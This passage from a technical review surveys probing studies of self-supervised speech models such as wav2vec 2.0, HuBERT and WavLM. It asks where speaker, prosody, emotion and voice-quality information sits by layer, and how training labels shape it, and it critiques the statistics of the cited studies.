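Chiu and colleagues made the broadest comparison (latest version 2026). They probed 11 models from four families: wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and UniSpeech-SAT, a relative of HuBERT with speaker-aware training. Six have 12 Transformer layers, four have 24 and the largest HuBERT has 48. For each layer and attribute, they trained a probe with one hidden layer of 500 units on 212,400 utterances from TextrolSpeech, which has 1,327 speakers.

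The table gives validation-set accuracy, in per cent, at each model's best layer. Layer 0 is the convolutional encoder. The last column covers five speaker embeddings that Chiu and colleagues probed for comparison.

| Attribute | Best layer, six 12-layer models | Best layer, five larger models | Accuracy, 11 speech models | Accuracy, speaker embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | 0–3 | 3–19 | 76.8–98.7 | 98.0–98.4 |
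| Gender | 3–4 | 4–19 | 98.8–99.4 | 99.4–99.7 |
| Pitch | 0–1 | 1–3 | 92.2–94.1 | 83.7–86.3 |
| Tempo | 8–11 | 15–48 | 84.8–87.7 | 67.5–68.7 |
| Energy | 0–4 | 3–19 | 67.1–73.4 | 64.6–67.4 |
| Emotion | 7–11 | 9–15 | 91.7–95.7 | 89.7–94.4 |

Pitch is easiest to recover from the first few layers of every model. Tempo is easiest to recover from much later layers, and in three of the larger models from the last layer. The probe can't compute phones per second from pooled activations, so it must use information about speaking rate that was already in the individual activations. Gender accuracy is high at every layer, and emotion accuracy changes little between the first layer and the last.

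Model size makes a large difference only for speaker identity. Speaker accuracy is 77 to 84% for the 12-layer models and 95 to 99% for the larger ones. WavLM allows a fairly clean comparison between the effects of model size and training data. Training the 12-layer version on 94,000 hours of audio instead of 960 raised speaker accuracy from 81.8% to 83.6%. The 24-layer version, trained on the same 94,000 hours, reached 98.7%.

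Part of this gap may come from how the probe was trained. Chiu and colleagues trained it for one pass through the data in each round, with 1,024 utterances per update. If one round is all the training a probe gets, it had only about 208 updates to learn 1,327 speakers. Accuracy would then partly reflect how fast the probe learns, and it would learn faster from activations that have more dimensions or larger values. Training the probes until their validation scores stopped improving would show whether this explains part of the gap.

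### Checking the scores

At an accuracy of 77%, the standard error on the 200 test utterances is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 200), or about 3 percentage points, compared with about 0.3 points on the much larger validation set. The energy results for four of the models show how much this matters:

| Model | Energy, validation set | Energy, test set |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 73.4% | 70.0% |
| WavLM-Large | 72.7% | 72.0% |
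| WavLM-Base-Plus | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| HuBERT-XLarge | 67.1% | 73.5% |

HuBERT-XLarge has the lowest validation score of all 11 models but shares second place on the test set. The rank correlation between the models' validation and test scores is only about 0.23. The validation ranking is more trustworthy. Chiu and colleagues also used the validation set to choose the best layer, but the scores have errors of about 0.3 points, so this can't have inflated them by much.

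Chiu and colleagues split the data by utterance, so the same speakers appear in both the training and validation sets. The probes for gender, pitch and energy may therefore be accurate partly because they recognise speakers.

Chiu and colleagues report emotion scores without the majority baseline, which is about 84%. All the emotional recordings come from five acted corpora, which make up 16% of the whole collection. Suppose they make up the same share of the validation set, and a probe classifies every recording from the other corpora correctly. To reach the best overall score, 95.7%, it must also classify (95.7 − 84)/16, or about 73%, of the recordings from the acted corpora correctly. The lowest score, 91.7%, implies about 48%. Both figures are well above the 12.5% expected from guessing, so the activations seem to contain information about emotion.

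### Does speaker identity return in the last layers?

Chiu and colleagues report that in several of the larger models, speaker accuracy falls at intermediate depths and then rises again. This is unexpected because researchers commonly assume that the last layers contain mainly linguistic information. The clearest case is wav2vec 2.0 Large, where the best layer for speaker identity is layer 19 of 24. In the other four large models, the best layer is between 3 and 6, so a later rise doesn't take accuracy above its early peak. The layer-by-layer curves come from the 200 test utterances, so a rise of two or three points in one model could be chance, but a similar dip in several models is harder to dismiss.

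Most other studies report that speaker accuracy declines in later layers. In *Where Does Timbre Hide?* (2026), accuracy for a 12-layer WavLM fell from about 97% in the first layers to 76% in the last four on the Mandarin corpus AISHELL-3. On AISHELL-1, another Mandarin corpus, it fell only from 99.8% to 94.8%, so the size of the decline depends heavily on the recordings. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) probes a language model that takes in audio without a separate speech encoder. Speaker accuracy stayed near its peak from about layer 3 to layer 8 and then dropped sharply, but probes could still recover gender well at the final layer.

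Neither result contradicts Chiu and colleagues, who report the return only for larger models of a different kind. *INSPIRE* (2026), a benchmark for searching speech recordings, is a closer test because it includes HuBERT-Large and WavLM-Large. Its searches on VCTK, a corpus of about 110 English speakers, worked better with lower to middle layers than with deeper ones. However, a search depends on what dominates the vectors, whereas a probe can pick out a weak component. Shen and colleagues predicted wav2vec 2.0 activations from attributes and found very similar trends in the small and large versions, except in the last two layers. The late peak in wav2vec 2.0 Large therefore needs to be replicated on a larger test set before anyone builds on it.

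### What speaker embeddings keep

The five speaker embeddings come from networks trained to verify speakers and, as expected, do very well on speaker identity and gender, although the best WavLM-Large layer is slightly better on speaker identity. On tempo, even the best embedding is 16 points below the worst speech model. How fast someone happens to be talking is little help in verifying who they are. A person's usual pitch is more useful, and encoding it may be enough to reach the embeddings' 84 to 86% on pitch.

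Chiu and colleagues conclude that probes recover prosody and emotion better from general speech models than from speaker embeddings. Their results clearly support this only for pitch and tempo. The speaker embedding CAM++ reaches 94.4% on emotion, higher than all six 12-layer speech models, and 67.4% on energy, slightly higher than the 48-layer HuBERT.

*Explaining Speaker and Spoof Embeddings via Probing* (Liu, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2024) compared a speaker embedding with the internal vectors of AASIST, a network that detects synthetic or converted voices. Probes tested both for ten traits. The speaker embedding gave more than 90% accuracy on speaker identity and gender. The AASIST vectors gave much lower accuracy on speaker identity but retained some information about gender, speaking rate, duration and especially F0. Neither predicted the signal-to-noise ratio well, probably because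 nearly all the recordings were equally clean.

Both also did badly on age and accent, but we can conclude little from this. Liu and colleagues held out about a tenth of the corpus's 107 speakers for testing, so the test set contained at most about 11 people for 15 age labels and 12 accents. They also treated each age as a separate category, so an error of one year counted as much as an error of twenty.

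Liu and colleagues then examined whether AASIST uses the traits it retains. Its scores had similar distributions for men and women, which they interpret to mean that the detector uses gender information to make its decisions independent of gender. A simpler explanation is that the information remains as a by-product and the detector does not use it. Large changes to the recordings' speed made detection worse, which they take as evidence that AASIST uses speaking rate. They concede that these changes probably also alter F0, so speaking rate may not be the cause.

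### Loudness, rooms and the spectrum

In ordinary corpora, loudness and room acoustics vary together with the speaker and the recording session. Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026), in *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*, separated these factors by altering one property of a recording at a time. They added simulated reverberation lasting up to 2 seconds, set loudness at random within a 30-decibel range, or shifted pitch by up to 6 semitones. They mainly studied CLAP, a model that learns to give a recording and its written description similar vectors. They also tested eight other models, using only the final layer.

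The table shows the R² of linear probes trained and tested on different VCTK speakers. The spectral centroid is the average of the frequencies in a sound, weighted by their strength, and is higher for brighter sounds. Martel and colleagues call the centroid "relative pitch" when they express it in semitones, but it doesn't measure the pitch of the voice.

| Model | Reverberation | Loudness | Centroid in hertz | Centroid in semitones |
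|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | 0.92 | 0.92 | below −1 | 0.75 |
| Whisper | 0.94 | 0.97 | −0.31 | 0.82 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.93 | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.79 |
| WavLM-Base | 0.91 | 0.68 | −0.82 | 0.84 |
| WavLM-Large | 0.97 | −0.01 | −0.87 | 0.86 |

Loudness is missing from wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM-Large, and even larger probes didn't recover it, because these models rescale every waveform to the same variance before processing it. This is hard to reconcile with the energy results of Chiu and colleagues, in which WavLM-Large and the large wav2vec 2.0 have the two highest validation scores. Chiu and colleagues may have skipped the rescaling, or their probes may have relied on cues that accompany loudness in natural speech. A raised voice has relatively more energy at high frequencies, and each speaker or corpus has a typical recording level.

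*Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features* (Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper, 2026) reports a direction in layer 6 of WavLM-Large that accounts for 40% of the variance in intensity. This result has the same ambiguity. Multiplying each natural recording by a random factor before probing would show whether the level itself matters.

If probes can read reverberation this well from every model, they can also use room acoustics to tell corpora apart. This is a serious risk in a collection such as TextrolSpeech, where the emotional recordings come from different corpora than most of the neutral ones.

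Martel and colleagues conclude that models encode reverberation and loudness almost linearly but the spectral centroid in hertz nonlinearly, because a more flexible probe raised the R² for the centroid to about 0.9. Their conclusion about the centroid is doubtful. Hertz and semitones measure the same quantity on different scales. If the errors are roughly normal, the semitone results for CLAP imply that the centroid has a standard deviation of about 6 semitones. Over that range the two scales correlate at about 0.97, so rescaling the semitone probe's output should explain about 70% of the variance in hertz.

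A fairly good linear probe should therefore exist, but training apparently failed to find it. An R² below −1 also suggests this, since a linear probe can always score about 0 by predicting the mean. A likely cause is that the probe learned in small steps while its targets were in the thousands. Fitting the probe by exact least squares, or standardising the targets first, would be a quick check.

They also measured the cosine similarity between the weight vectors of linear probes trained on CLAP with different kinds of audio. Two random directions in 512 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.035. For loudness, all pairs of datasets gave between 0.29 and 0.60, so the directions were related but far from identical. For reverberation, speech and single musical notes gave 0.46, and two music collections gave 0.86. For the centroid in semitones, most pairs were close to chance.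 A probe trained on music may therefore use a different direction for brightness than one trained on speech, even when both work well on their own data.

CLAP also produces vectors for text, so Martel and colleagues applied the reverberation probe to written descriptions. It predicted 0.82 seconds for "slightly reverberant" and 1.80 seconds for "highly reverberant", but only 0.89 seconds for "cathedral", less than for "concert hall". The same experiment with loudness gave no consistent order. They used a handful of phrases and present the result as a demonstration.

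### Emotion and its acoustic ingredients

A probe can detect anger without showing whether it relies on loudness, pitch or something else. In *Explaining Deep Learning Embeddings for Speech Emotion Recognition*, Dixit, Catania and colleagues (2024) tried to find out by predicting eGeMAPS acoustic descriptors from the WavLM-Large dimensions most useful for detecting emotion. They used two corpora of acted English, RAVDESS and SAVEE, and averaged the activations over each utterance. For each emotion, they trained a linear classifier to separate it from neutral speech, then ranked the 1,024 dimensions by Shapley value, which measures how much one input contributes to a prediction.

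The Shapley value of input i averages the change in the prediction f when i joins each possible group S of the other inputs:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs. Suppose a probe predicts a pitch of 150 Hz without information from either of two dimensions, A and B, 170 Hz with only A, 160 Hz with only B, and 200 Hz with both. A adds 20 Hz by itself and 40 Hz when B is present, so its Shapley value is the average, 30 Hz. B adds 10 Hz by itself and 30 Hz when A is present, so its Shapley value is 20 Hz. The two values add up to the full 50 Hz increase.

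The classifiers reached their best scores with only 20 to 130 of the 1,024 dimensions. With all dimensions, WavLM did at least as well as eGeMAPS on every emotion in both corpora, though its lead varied widely. In SAVEE, the F1 score for disgust was 98.8% with WavLM and 62.4% with eGeMAPS, while both scored 99.4% for anger.

Next, Dixit and colleagues predicted each acoustic descriptor twice, from all dimensions and from the selected ones. They combined the prediction errors (RMSE, the root of the mean squared error) into a score they call information increase:

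information increase = (RMSE_all / RMSE_selected) × (1 / RMSE_selected)

For nearly all emotions, energy descriptors scored highest, followed by those for frequency, spectral shape and timing. Dixit and colleagues suggest that WavLM's advantage comes from energy information, but they acknowledge that the classifiers may also use information outside eGeMAPS.

The score doesn't support this ranking very well, because it mixes how much the prediction improves with how predictable the descriptor already was. Suppose the error for one descriptor worsens from 0.4 with all dimensions to 0.5 with the selected ones, which gives a score of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If the error for another improves from 1.0 to 0.8, it scores 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.56. The first descriptor ranks higher, even though the selected dimensions predict it less well than the full set does. The selected dimensions also can't contain more information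 than the full set, so they can give a lower error only because a regression with fewer inputs overfits less. Overfitting is a real concern with corpora this small.

The energy group also includes shimmer and the harmonics-to-noise ratio, which describe the regularity of the voice, so it could score highest even if WavLM-Large contained no information about absolute loudness. Dixit and colleagues attribute the low scores for timing to pooling.

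### Hoarse, nasal and bright voices

Rautenberg, Kuhlmann and colleagues (2023) also used Shapley values, in *On Feature Importance and Interpretability of Speaker Representations*, to examine where a speaker embedding holds information about the voice. They trained a network without speaker labels to separate slowly changing features of speech from quickly changing ones, and used the 64-number vector representing the slow features as the embedding. They compared it with a conventional 256-number embedding. The recordings came from 300 German speakers.

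Regressions on the 64-number embedding predicted average pitch with an R² of up to 0.97 and smoothed cepstral peak prominence, a measure of how clearly periodic the voice is, with an R² of up to 0.75. Contributions to the pitch prediction were spread over all 64 dimensions. Classifiers for hoarseness and nasality, trained on an expert phonetician's labels (81 speakers marked as hoarse and 59 as nasal), reached F1 scores of only 55 to 63% with either embedding. Guessing would give about 50%, since each fold had equal numbers of speakers with and without the quality.

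The hoarseness labels can't be mostly noise, because an earlier study of the same recordings, cited by Rautenberg and colleagues, predicted hoarseness with an F1 of 87% from six acoustic measures of selected vowels. Rautenberg and colleagues blame their classifiers' failure on averaging over the whole recording, which dilutes the moments when hoarseness is audible. Another possible cause is the shortage of labelled speakers. With 81 hoarse speakers and 81 others, each classifier had only about 120 people to learn from, and it is much easier to learn from six relevant measures than from 64 or 256 numbers when the group is that small. The failure is therefore weak evidence that the embeddings lack information about hoarseness, especially since they contain cepstral peak prominence, one of the measures the earlier study used.

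Learned vectors and acoustic measurements predicted timbre words almost equally well. Chiu, Xiao and colleagues predicted which of two speakers sounds brighter, hoarser or more magnetic. They gave a small network the averages and coefficients of variation of 13 measurements, including F0, four formants, energy and cepstral peak prominence. With these 26 inputs, it was right on 82.9% of the test pairs. WavLM-Large reached 83.1% with a method from *CUHK-EE Systems for the vTAD Challenge at NCMMSC 2025* (2025) that learns how to combine all 25 layer outputs. Its last layer alone reached 80.1%, and a conventional speaker embedding reached 70.4%.

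The test set has 91,600 pairs of recordings but only 11 men and 12 women. They form at most 121 same-gender pairs of speakers, each labeled for one to three timbre words. If each label counts as one independent case, the standard error is at least 2 percentage points. The acoustic measures and the best WavLM system are therefore indistinguishable on this test. The acoustic measures' lead over WavLM's last layer is also uncertain, but their lead over the speaker embedding is much more convincing. Their result is impressive because their comparison network has only about 11,000 weights, while the one for WavLM has 10.7 million.

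Chiu, Xiao and colleagues also argue that variation over time is important for timbre, because several coefficients of variation had large weights in their network. Training a second network on only the 13 averages would test this more directly. Large weights can also result from correlated inputs, and formants and measures of spectral slope are often correlated.

### Breathy and creaky voices

Speech models did much better in a study of singing. In *voice2mode*, Justus, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) classified sustained vowels as breathy, neutral, flow or pressed, which differ in how tightly the singer closes the vocal folds. Layer 5 of a 24-layer HuBERT gave 95.7% accuracy, compared with 79.9% for an averaged spectrogram. Two wav2vec 2.0 models reached about 90%, and the best layer in both was the convolutional encoder. The models had been fine-tuned for speech recognition, which may have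 made their later layers less useful for this task.

All 763 recordings come from one soprano. The classifiers never had to separate a breathy voice from a voice that simply belongs to someone else. Comparing the three voice-quality results makes the differences in data clear:

| Attribute | Speakers | Source of labels | Learned vectors | Acoustic measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoarseness | 300 | one phonetician | F1 55–59% | F1 87%, from six measures |
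| Timbre words | 101 | experts comparing pairs | 83.1% accuracy | 82.9%, from 26 measures |
| Singing mode | 1 | annotated vowel recordings | 95.7% accuracy | 79.9%, from a spectrogram |

The choice of acoustic measures probably explains part of the disagreement. Researchers picked the measures for hoarseness and timbre because phoneticians already associate them with voice quality. Justus and colleagues used general descriptions of the spectrum, so their result doesn't show that HuBERT would beat well-chosen measures. The models also differ, since the hoarseness study used speaker embeddings, while the singing study could choose the best layer of a speech model. Probing HuBERT's early layers for hoarseness in the 300 German speakers would help separate the effect of the model from the effect of the data.

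Lameris and colleagues tested whether voice quality changes a model's output, without probing its activations. They gave a multilingual wav2vec 2.0 model, fine-tuned to recognise emotion, the same sentences in ordinary, breathy and creaky voice. Breathy voice increased predictions of "calm" and "neutral" and reduced predictions of "fearful" and "surprised". Creaky voice reduced predictions of "fearful" and "happy". Since the words were the same, these changes must have come from the sound.

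Lameris and colleagues also asked an open speech model, LFMAudio2, for career advice, interview decisions, stories and emotional support, and had a language model rate the answers. All the altered voices led to lower salary offers and weaker leadership endorsements, as did women's voices compared with men's. The effect of breathy voice on career advice is unclear because the paper's results section links it to science and technology jobs, while the conclusion links it to care-oriented responses. OpenAI's speech system classified every voice as male, so the researchers excluded it from the main experiments.

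These experiments show that changing the voice changes a model's answer, but they don't identify which attribute is responsible, because converting speech to breathy or creaky voice alters both spectral tilt and the regularity of vocal-fold vibration. The conversion may also leave artefacts that a model responds to. Running the speech through the same software while changing only one of these attributes would help to isolate the cause.

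## Experiments that change how the model was trained

Most of the models in the studies so far were trained and released by other people. Comparing released models rarely shows why their scores differ. *BabAR* (2026), a study of phoneme recognition in young children's speech, reports an error rate of 52.2% after fine-tuning a multilingual wav2vec 2.0 and 57.5% after fine-tuning an English one. But released models also differ in architecture, software and amount of training data, so this comparison can't show that the extra languages alone caused the gap.

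Researchers who train the models themselves can change one thing and keep the rest fixed. Suppose a voicing probe scores 92% on a network trained on speech, 85% when the same network is trained on other sounds, and 70% when its weights are random. The audio and the architecture alone account for 70%, training on sounds of any kind adds 15 points, and training on speech adds another 7. Probing only the finished speech model would give the 92% without separating these contributions.

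### Speech, other sounds or no training

*Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information* (Martin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) makes this three-way comparison with HuBERT. It tests whether the model groups sounds by how they sound or by their role in the language. English speakers release the [p] in "peak" with a puff of air, called aspiration. The [p] in "speak" has no puff and sounds much like the [b] in "beak", but English treats the two [p] sounds as the same phoneme.

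| Contrast | One side | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| Phonetic (how it sounds) | peak | speak, beak |
| Phonemic (its role in English) | peak, speak | beak |

The recordings contain 26,793 real words and 9,592 made-up ones, all from one speaker. Martin and colleagues averaged the activations over each consonant and fitted linear probes, then did the same for [t] and [d] and for [k] and [g]. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.

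A probe could solve the phonemic task by detecting either a puff of air or a preceding [s]. To prevent this, Martin and colleagues added a third class of sounds that also follow [s], such as the [k] in "skip", and required the probe to separate all three. But a linear probe can still use the preceding [s] if it also detects that the lips closed, which distinguishes "speak" from "skip". This may be why the random and non-speech networks did better on the phonemic contrast than on the phonetic one. That result surprised Martin and colleagues, since a network that has never processed speech can't have learned English phonemes. Their suggested explanation is that this speaker's "speak" and "beak" consonants don't sound as alike as the design assumes.

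With full activations, the network trained on speech and the one trained on non-speech audio both scored nearly perfectly in the Transformer layers. The random network did far worse there, though better than chance. Training clearly helped, but this test can't show that the training audio had to be speech.

Martin and colleagues then made the task harder by keeping only the first d principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. They chose d with four other probing tasks. Two were tasks the model should manage (consonant or vowel, stressed or unstressed vowel), with scores P₁ and P₂. The other two asked whether the sound four positions earlier or later was a consonant or a vowel, which a vector describing the current sound should not reveal, with scores N₁ and N₂. For each network they took the d that maximised

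S(d) = Σ over layers (P₁ + P₂ − N₁ − N₂)

This gave 16 components for the speech and random networks and 8 for the non-speech network. On the reduced activations, the speech network did best on the aspiration contrasts. Because the speech and random networks had the same number of components, the speech network's lead over the random one is good evidence that training made these contrasts prominent. Its lead over the non-speech network is harder to interpret, because that network had only 8. Comparing the speech and non-speech networks at 8 components and again at 16 would show whether the unequal counts explain that lead.

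### Scores during training

Probing a finished model also does not reveal when it learned an attribute. Tanibata and colleagues trained HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 from scratch on 960 hours of English audiobooks and saved checkpoints starting at 100 updates. At each checkpoint they trained probes with one hidden layer of 256 units on all 12 Transformer layers.

HuBERT's first stage trained for 250,000 updates on cluster labels made from MFCCs. The second stage trained a new network from random weights for 400,000 updates, using labels from the first network's sixth layer. The table shows scores at the best layer, measured by R² for absolute pitch and F1 for everything else.

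| Attribute | Early score | Final HuBERT | Final wav2vec 2.0 | Best final layer (HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute pitch | 0.82 at 10,000 updates | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1, 1 |
| Pitch above or below the speaker's median | 0.74 at 100 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 7, 5 |
| Phone boundaries | 0.65–0.68 at 100 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 4, 1 |
| Word stress | 0.58–0.60 at 100 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 7, 8 |
| Phoneme, 38 classes | 0.18 at 100 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 9, 8 |

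After 100 updates a network is still almost untrained, so the early scores mostly reflect the audio and the architecture. For relative pitch, where guessing gives about 0.5, roughly two thirds of the final improvement over chance is present by this point. Phoneme scores come almost entirely from training. HuBERT's phoneme score was 0.48 after 5,000 updates and 0.60 after 50,000, and was still improving at the end.

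Absolute pitch was easiest to predict from layer 1 at every checkpoint. As training went on, pitch became harder to predict from the middle layers, while phonemes became easier to recover from them. The score for pitch fell to about 0.69 at layer 8 of the final HuBERT.

Research on infants suggests that models might learn melody and rhythm before consonants and vowels. Tanibata and colleagues reject this prediction because phone boundaries, which belong with consonants and vowels, were among the first attributes learned, while phoneme identity came late. They conclude that the order depends on how far an attribute is from the acoustic surface. Their evidence against the infant order is clearer than their evidence for this explanation. They class word stress as a surface cue, but its score started near 0.6, HuBERT was still improving on it after 50,000 updates, and the middle layers scored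 best. The stress data also cover only 4.6 minutes of speech from 10 speakers.

De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, had already proposed this explanation after following nine levels of structure, from acoustics to syntax. They trained six models on 831 hours of Dutch: two runs each of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT with MFCC labels and HuBERT with sixth-layer labels. Instead of classifier accuracy, they mostly measured how the activations are arranged. For phones, syllables and words, they projected the activations onto directions that separate the categories and calculated a silhouette score on held-out examples. For one example this is

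(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to examples of its own category and b its average distance to those of the nearest other category. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and 0 means no grouping.

In wav2vec 2.0, similarity to the acoustic measurements levelled off first, after about 10,000 updates. Around the same point, most scores for phones, syllables and words overtook those of a wav2vec 2.0 trained on 900 hours of non-speech audio. Parts of speech took about 25,000 updates and grammatical relations between words about 50,000. The order was similar in both runs, but it is only approximate, because the levels are scored in different ways, and a correlation and a silhouette score may approach their maximums at different rates. The non-speech comparison is cleaner for wav2vec 2.0 than for HuBERT, because the researchers had no HuBERT trained on non-speech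 audio.

### Changing the labels

HuBERT's two training stages allow a more controlled comparison because they use the same architecture and objective with different labels. After 250,000 updates, phonemes were easiest to recover from layer 5 of Tanibata and colleagues' network trained with MFCC labels, and from layer 9 of their network trained with sixth-layer labels. A linear probe gave the same two layers, so the shift doesn't depend on the probe's hidden layer.

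The exact layer numbers are fragile. At layer 5, the lead over the next best layer was less than 0.002, and each network was trained only once. Averages over groups of layers are more reliable, although here the network with sixth-layer labels had 400,000 updates rather than 250,000:

| Layers | Phoneme F1, MFCC labels | Phoneme F1, sixth-layer labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 5–8 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
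| 10–12 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

The scores with MFCC labels are nearly flat across layers, so it is more accurate to say that the upper layers improved than that the peak moved. With a linear probe, the average for layers 10 to 12 rose even more, from 0.56 to 0.72.

Comparing HuBERT with wav2vec 2.0 is much less informative. The two models have different objectives, and wav2vec 2.0 also learns its own labels during training. In Tanibata and colleagues' set-up, wav2vec 2.0 processed almost four times as much audio per update as HuBERT, and about six times as much in total as the final HuBERT network. Its higher phoneme score could come from any of these differences.

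Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, separated the effect of the training objective from that of the labels. They made a version of HuBERT with the wav2vec 2.0 objective, which is to pick the right label from 101 candidates. They trained this version and the original with both kinds of label, for 250,000 updates each. The sixth-layer labels came from an ordinary HuBERT and were the same for both versions. Huo and Dunbar scored the layers by canonical correlation with phoneme, word and speaker identity.

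Changing the labels had a large effect, while changing the objective had very little. With MFCC labels, the correlation with word identity peaked at about 0.60 in layers 6 and 7 and fell almost to its starting level by the last layer. With sixth-layer labels, it peaked at about 0.66 in layer 9 and fell much less. Phoneme correlations also fell less in the last layers with these labels, while speaker correlations dropped there.

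Longer training doesn't explain the result, because a standard wav2vec 2.0 trained for 500,000 updates, as many as two HuBERT stages together, behaved like the models with MFCC labels. A third stage of HuBERT, using labels from layer 9 of the previous stage, raised word correlations again and lowered speaker correlations in the last layers. Huo and Dunbar suggest that a network's middle layers emphasise some information and suppress the rest, and that clustering those layers gives the next network the same emphasis.

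Their speaker results are also relevant to whether speaker information returns in the last layers. With MFCC labels, speaker correlation was highest in the last layers, which fits the late peak that Chiu and colleagues found in the large wav2vec 2.0. But all the 12-layer models in Chiu and colleagues' study had their best speaker scores in layers 0 to 3, so the two sets of results still don't agree.

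The number of clusters changed along with the source of the labels. Huo and Dunbar used 100 clusters for the MFCC labels and 500 for the sixth-layer labels, as in the original HuBERT recipe. Finer labels might help the upper layers regardless of where they come from. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because word correlations improved again in the third stage, which also used 500 clusters. *Investigating the 'Autoencoder Behavior' in Speech Self-Supervised Models* (Vielzeuf, 2024) provides similar evidence. Vielzeuf replaced HuBERT's two stages with ten shorter ones, using 100 clusters throughout but making each stage longer than the last and taking labels from progressively higher layers. The best layer for word information moved from 9 to 11. With ten stages of equal length, however, the model was worse at speech recognition than with the original recipe, so adding stages is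 not enough by itself. Training a HuBERT on 500 MFCC clusters would test the effect of cluster number directly.

The Dutch models of de Heer Kloots and colleagues followed the same pattern as the English ones. With sixth-layer labels, phone, syllable and word-form scores stayed high in the last layers, and the best score was higher than with MFCC labels for every attribute except acoustics. The best score rose even for parts of speech and grammatical relations, on which the layer that supplied the labels scored no better than the non-speech model, so the new network had learned more than could easily be recovered from its labels.

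### Changing part of a label

HuBERT assigns each frame to one cluster. S-JEPA, a newer speech model, learns from soft labels that spread probability over 100 clusters. A frame might get 0.7 for cluster 12, 0.2 for cluster 40 and 0.1 for cluster 7. In *Cluster Assignments in Soft Targets Shape Speech Representations*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters which clusters get the smaller probabilities. For comparison, they trained networks on altered labels, which in this example would keep 0.7 on cluster 12 but give the 0.2 and 0.1 to randomly chosen clusters. Each frame kept the same altered label throughout training.

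The researchers trained each version three times on 20 hours of speech, for 10,000 updates, using the same starting weights and data order within each pair. They used linear probes to predict phones and the acceleration of the spectrum, which is how quickly its rate of change was changing. Before probing for acceleration, they removed the part of it that the current spectrum, the phone and several other variables could predict.

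| Advantage of the original labels | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone accuracy, percentage points | 1.55 | 0.12 | 1.07 |
| Spectral acceleration, R² | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.017 |

All six differences favour the original labels, but the phone result is weak. The average phone gain is 0.9 points with a standard error of 0.4, and a t-test on three runs gives a p-value of about 0.16, compared with about 0.02 for spectral acceleration. He and colleagues report confidence intervals from resampling the 40 test speakers, which don't account for variation between training runs. They also continued training the pair from run A, which had the largest phone gap, using S-JEPA's normal second phase, in which each network learns from labels based on its own activations. After 100,000 more updates, the phone gap was 1.77 points, but the spectral gap had shrunk to 0.005.

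He and colleagues conclude that the assignment of the smaller probabilities affects what the network learns, but they haven't ruled out noise as a simpler explanation. The altered labels add noise to training because the network can't predict a random assignment that differs from frame to frame, whereas it can predict the original probabilities from the audio. Using the same reshuffling for every frame with the same top cluster would keep the labels predictable while still breaking the relations between clusters. If the phone gap remained, noise would be a poor explanation for it.

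### How many training runs support each result

Training a speech model takes days on several processors, so most of these studies trained each version only once.

| Study | Versions compared | Runs of each |
|---|---|---|
| Martin and colleagues | speech, non-speech, random weights | 1 |
| Huo and Dunbar | two objectives, each with two kinds of label | 1 |
| Tanibata and colleagues | HuBERT with two kinds of label, wav2vec 2.0 | 1 |
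| de Heer Kloots and colleagues | HuBERT with two kinds of label, wav2vec 2.0 | 2 |
| He and colleagues | original and altered soft labels | 3 |

Repeating the probe doesn't make up for using only one trained network. Each of Huo and Dunbar's scores averages nine analyses of the same trained network. Martin and colleagues compared HuBERT with one random network, and the permutation test from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* can't give a p-value below 0.5 with only one random network.

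Results can differ considerably between runs. In He and colleagues' experiment, the phone gain was 13 times larger in one run than in another. One of the two Dutch HuBERTs with sixth-layer labels became unstable after 100,000 updates, so the researchers had to leave it out of their later comparison.

The effect of HuBERT's labels is the best supported of these findings, because four research groups trained their own models and found that using labels from an earlier network improved linguistic scores in the upper layers. They used two languages and several measures. But nearly all of that evidence concerns phones and words in 12-layer models. Tanibata and colleagues found no comparable improvement in the upper layers for relative pitch, and none of the four groups tested emotion or voice quality.

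## From a named category to a direction in the model

A linear probe for voicing learns a weight vector, which gives a direction in activation space. Calling this the model's voicing direction implies that voiced and voiceless sounds differ in the same way throughout the space, so that adding one vector to the activations for [p], [t] or [k] moves each towards its voiced partner. This is a much stronger claim than reporting the probe's score, because a probe can score very well even if the difference varies from sound to sound.

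### Any grouping of phones is separable

Suppose a speech model distinguishes 39 English phones but represents nothing that any of them have in common. The average activations of the phones are then 39 points in a space of 768 dimensions. To separate the voiced phones from the others, a probe needs weights w and an offset b such that

w·m_i + b = y_i for i = 1, …, 39

where m_i is the average activation for phone i, and y_i is +1 if the phone is voiced and −1 if it isn't. This gives 39 equations with 769 unknowns. If the points are in general position, meaning here that no average is a weighted mean of the others (even with negative weights), the equations have a solution for every possible choice of the y_i. There are 2³⁹ such choices, or about 550 billion. Voicing is one of them, and so is any grouping made by tossing a coin for each phone.

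Real frames scatter around these averages, which makes arbitrary groupings harder to learn, but a probe can often still learn them. Suppose the averages all lie at distance r from the origin and at right angles to each other. A boundary between two phones can then be 0.71r from both averages, but the best boundary for an arbitrary, roughly even split of all 39 is only r/√39, or 0.16r, from each. If frames scatter around their averages with a standard deviation of 0.1r in every direction, a probe for the arbitrary grouping is still right on about 95% of frames. A voicing probe with the same score would therefore be no evidence that the model encodes anything beyond phone identity.

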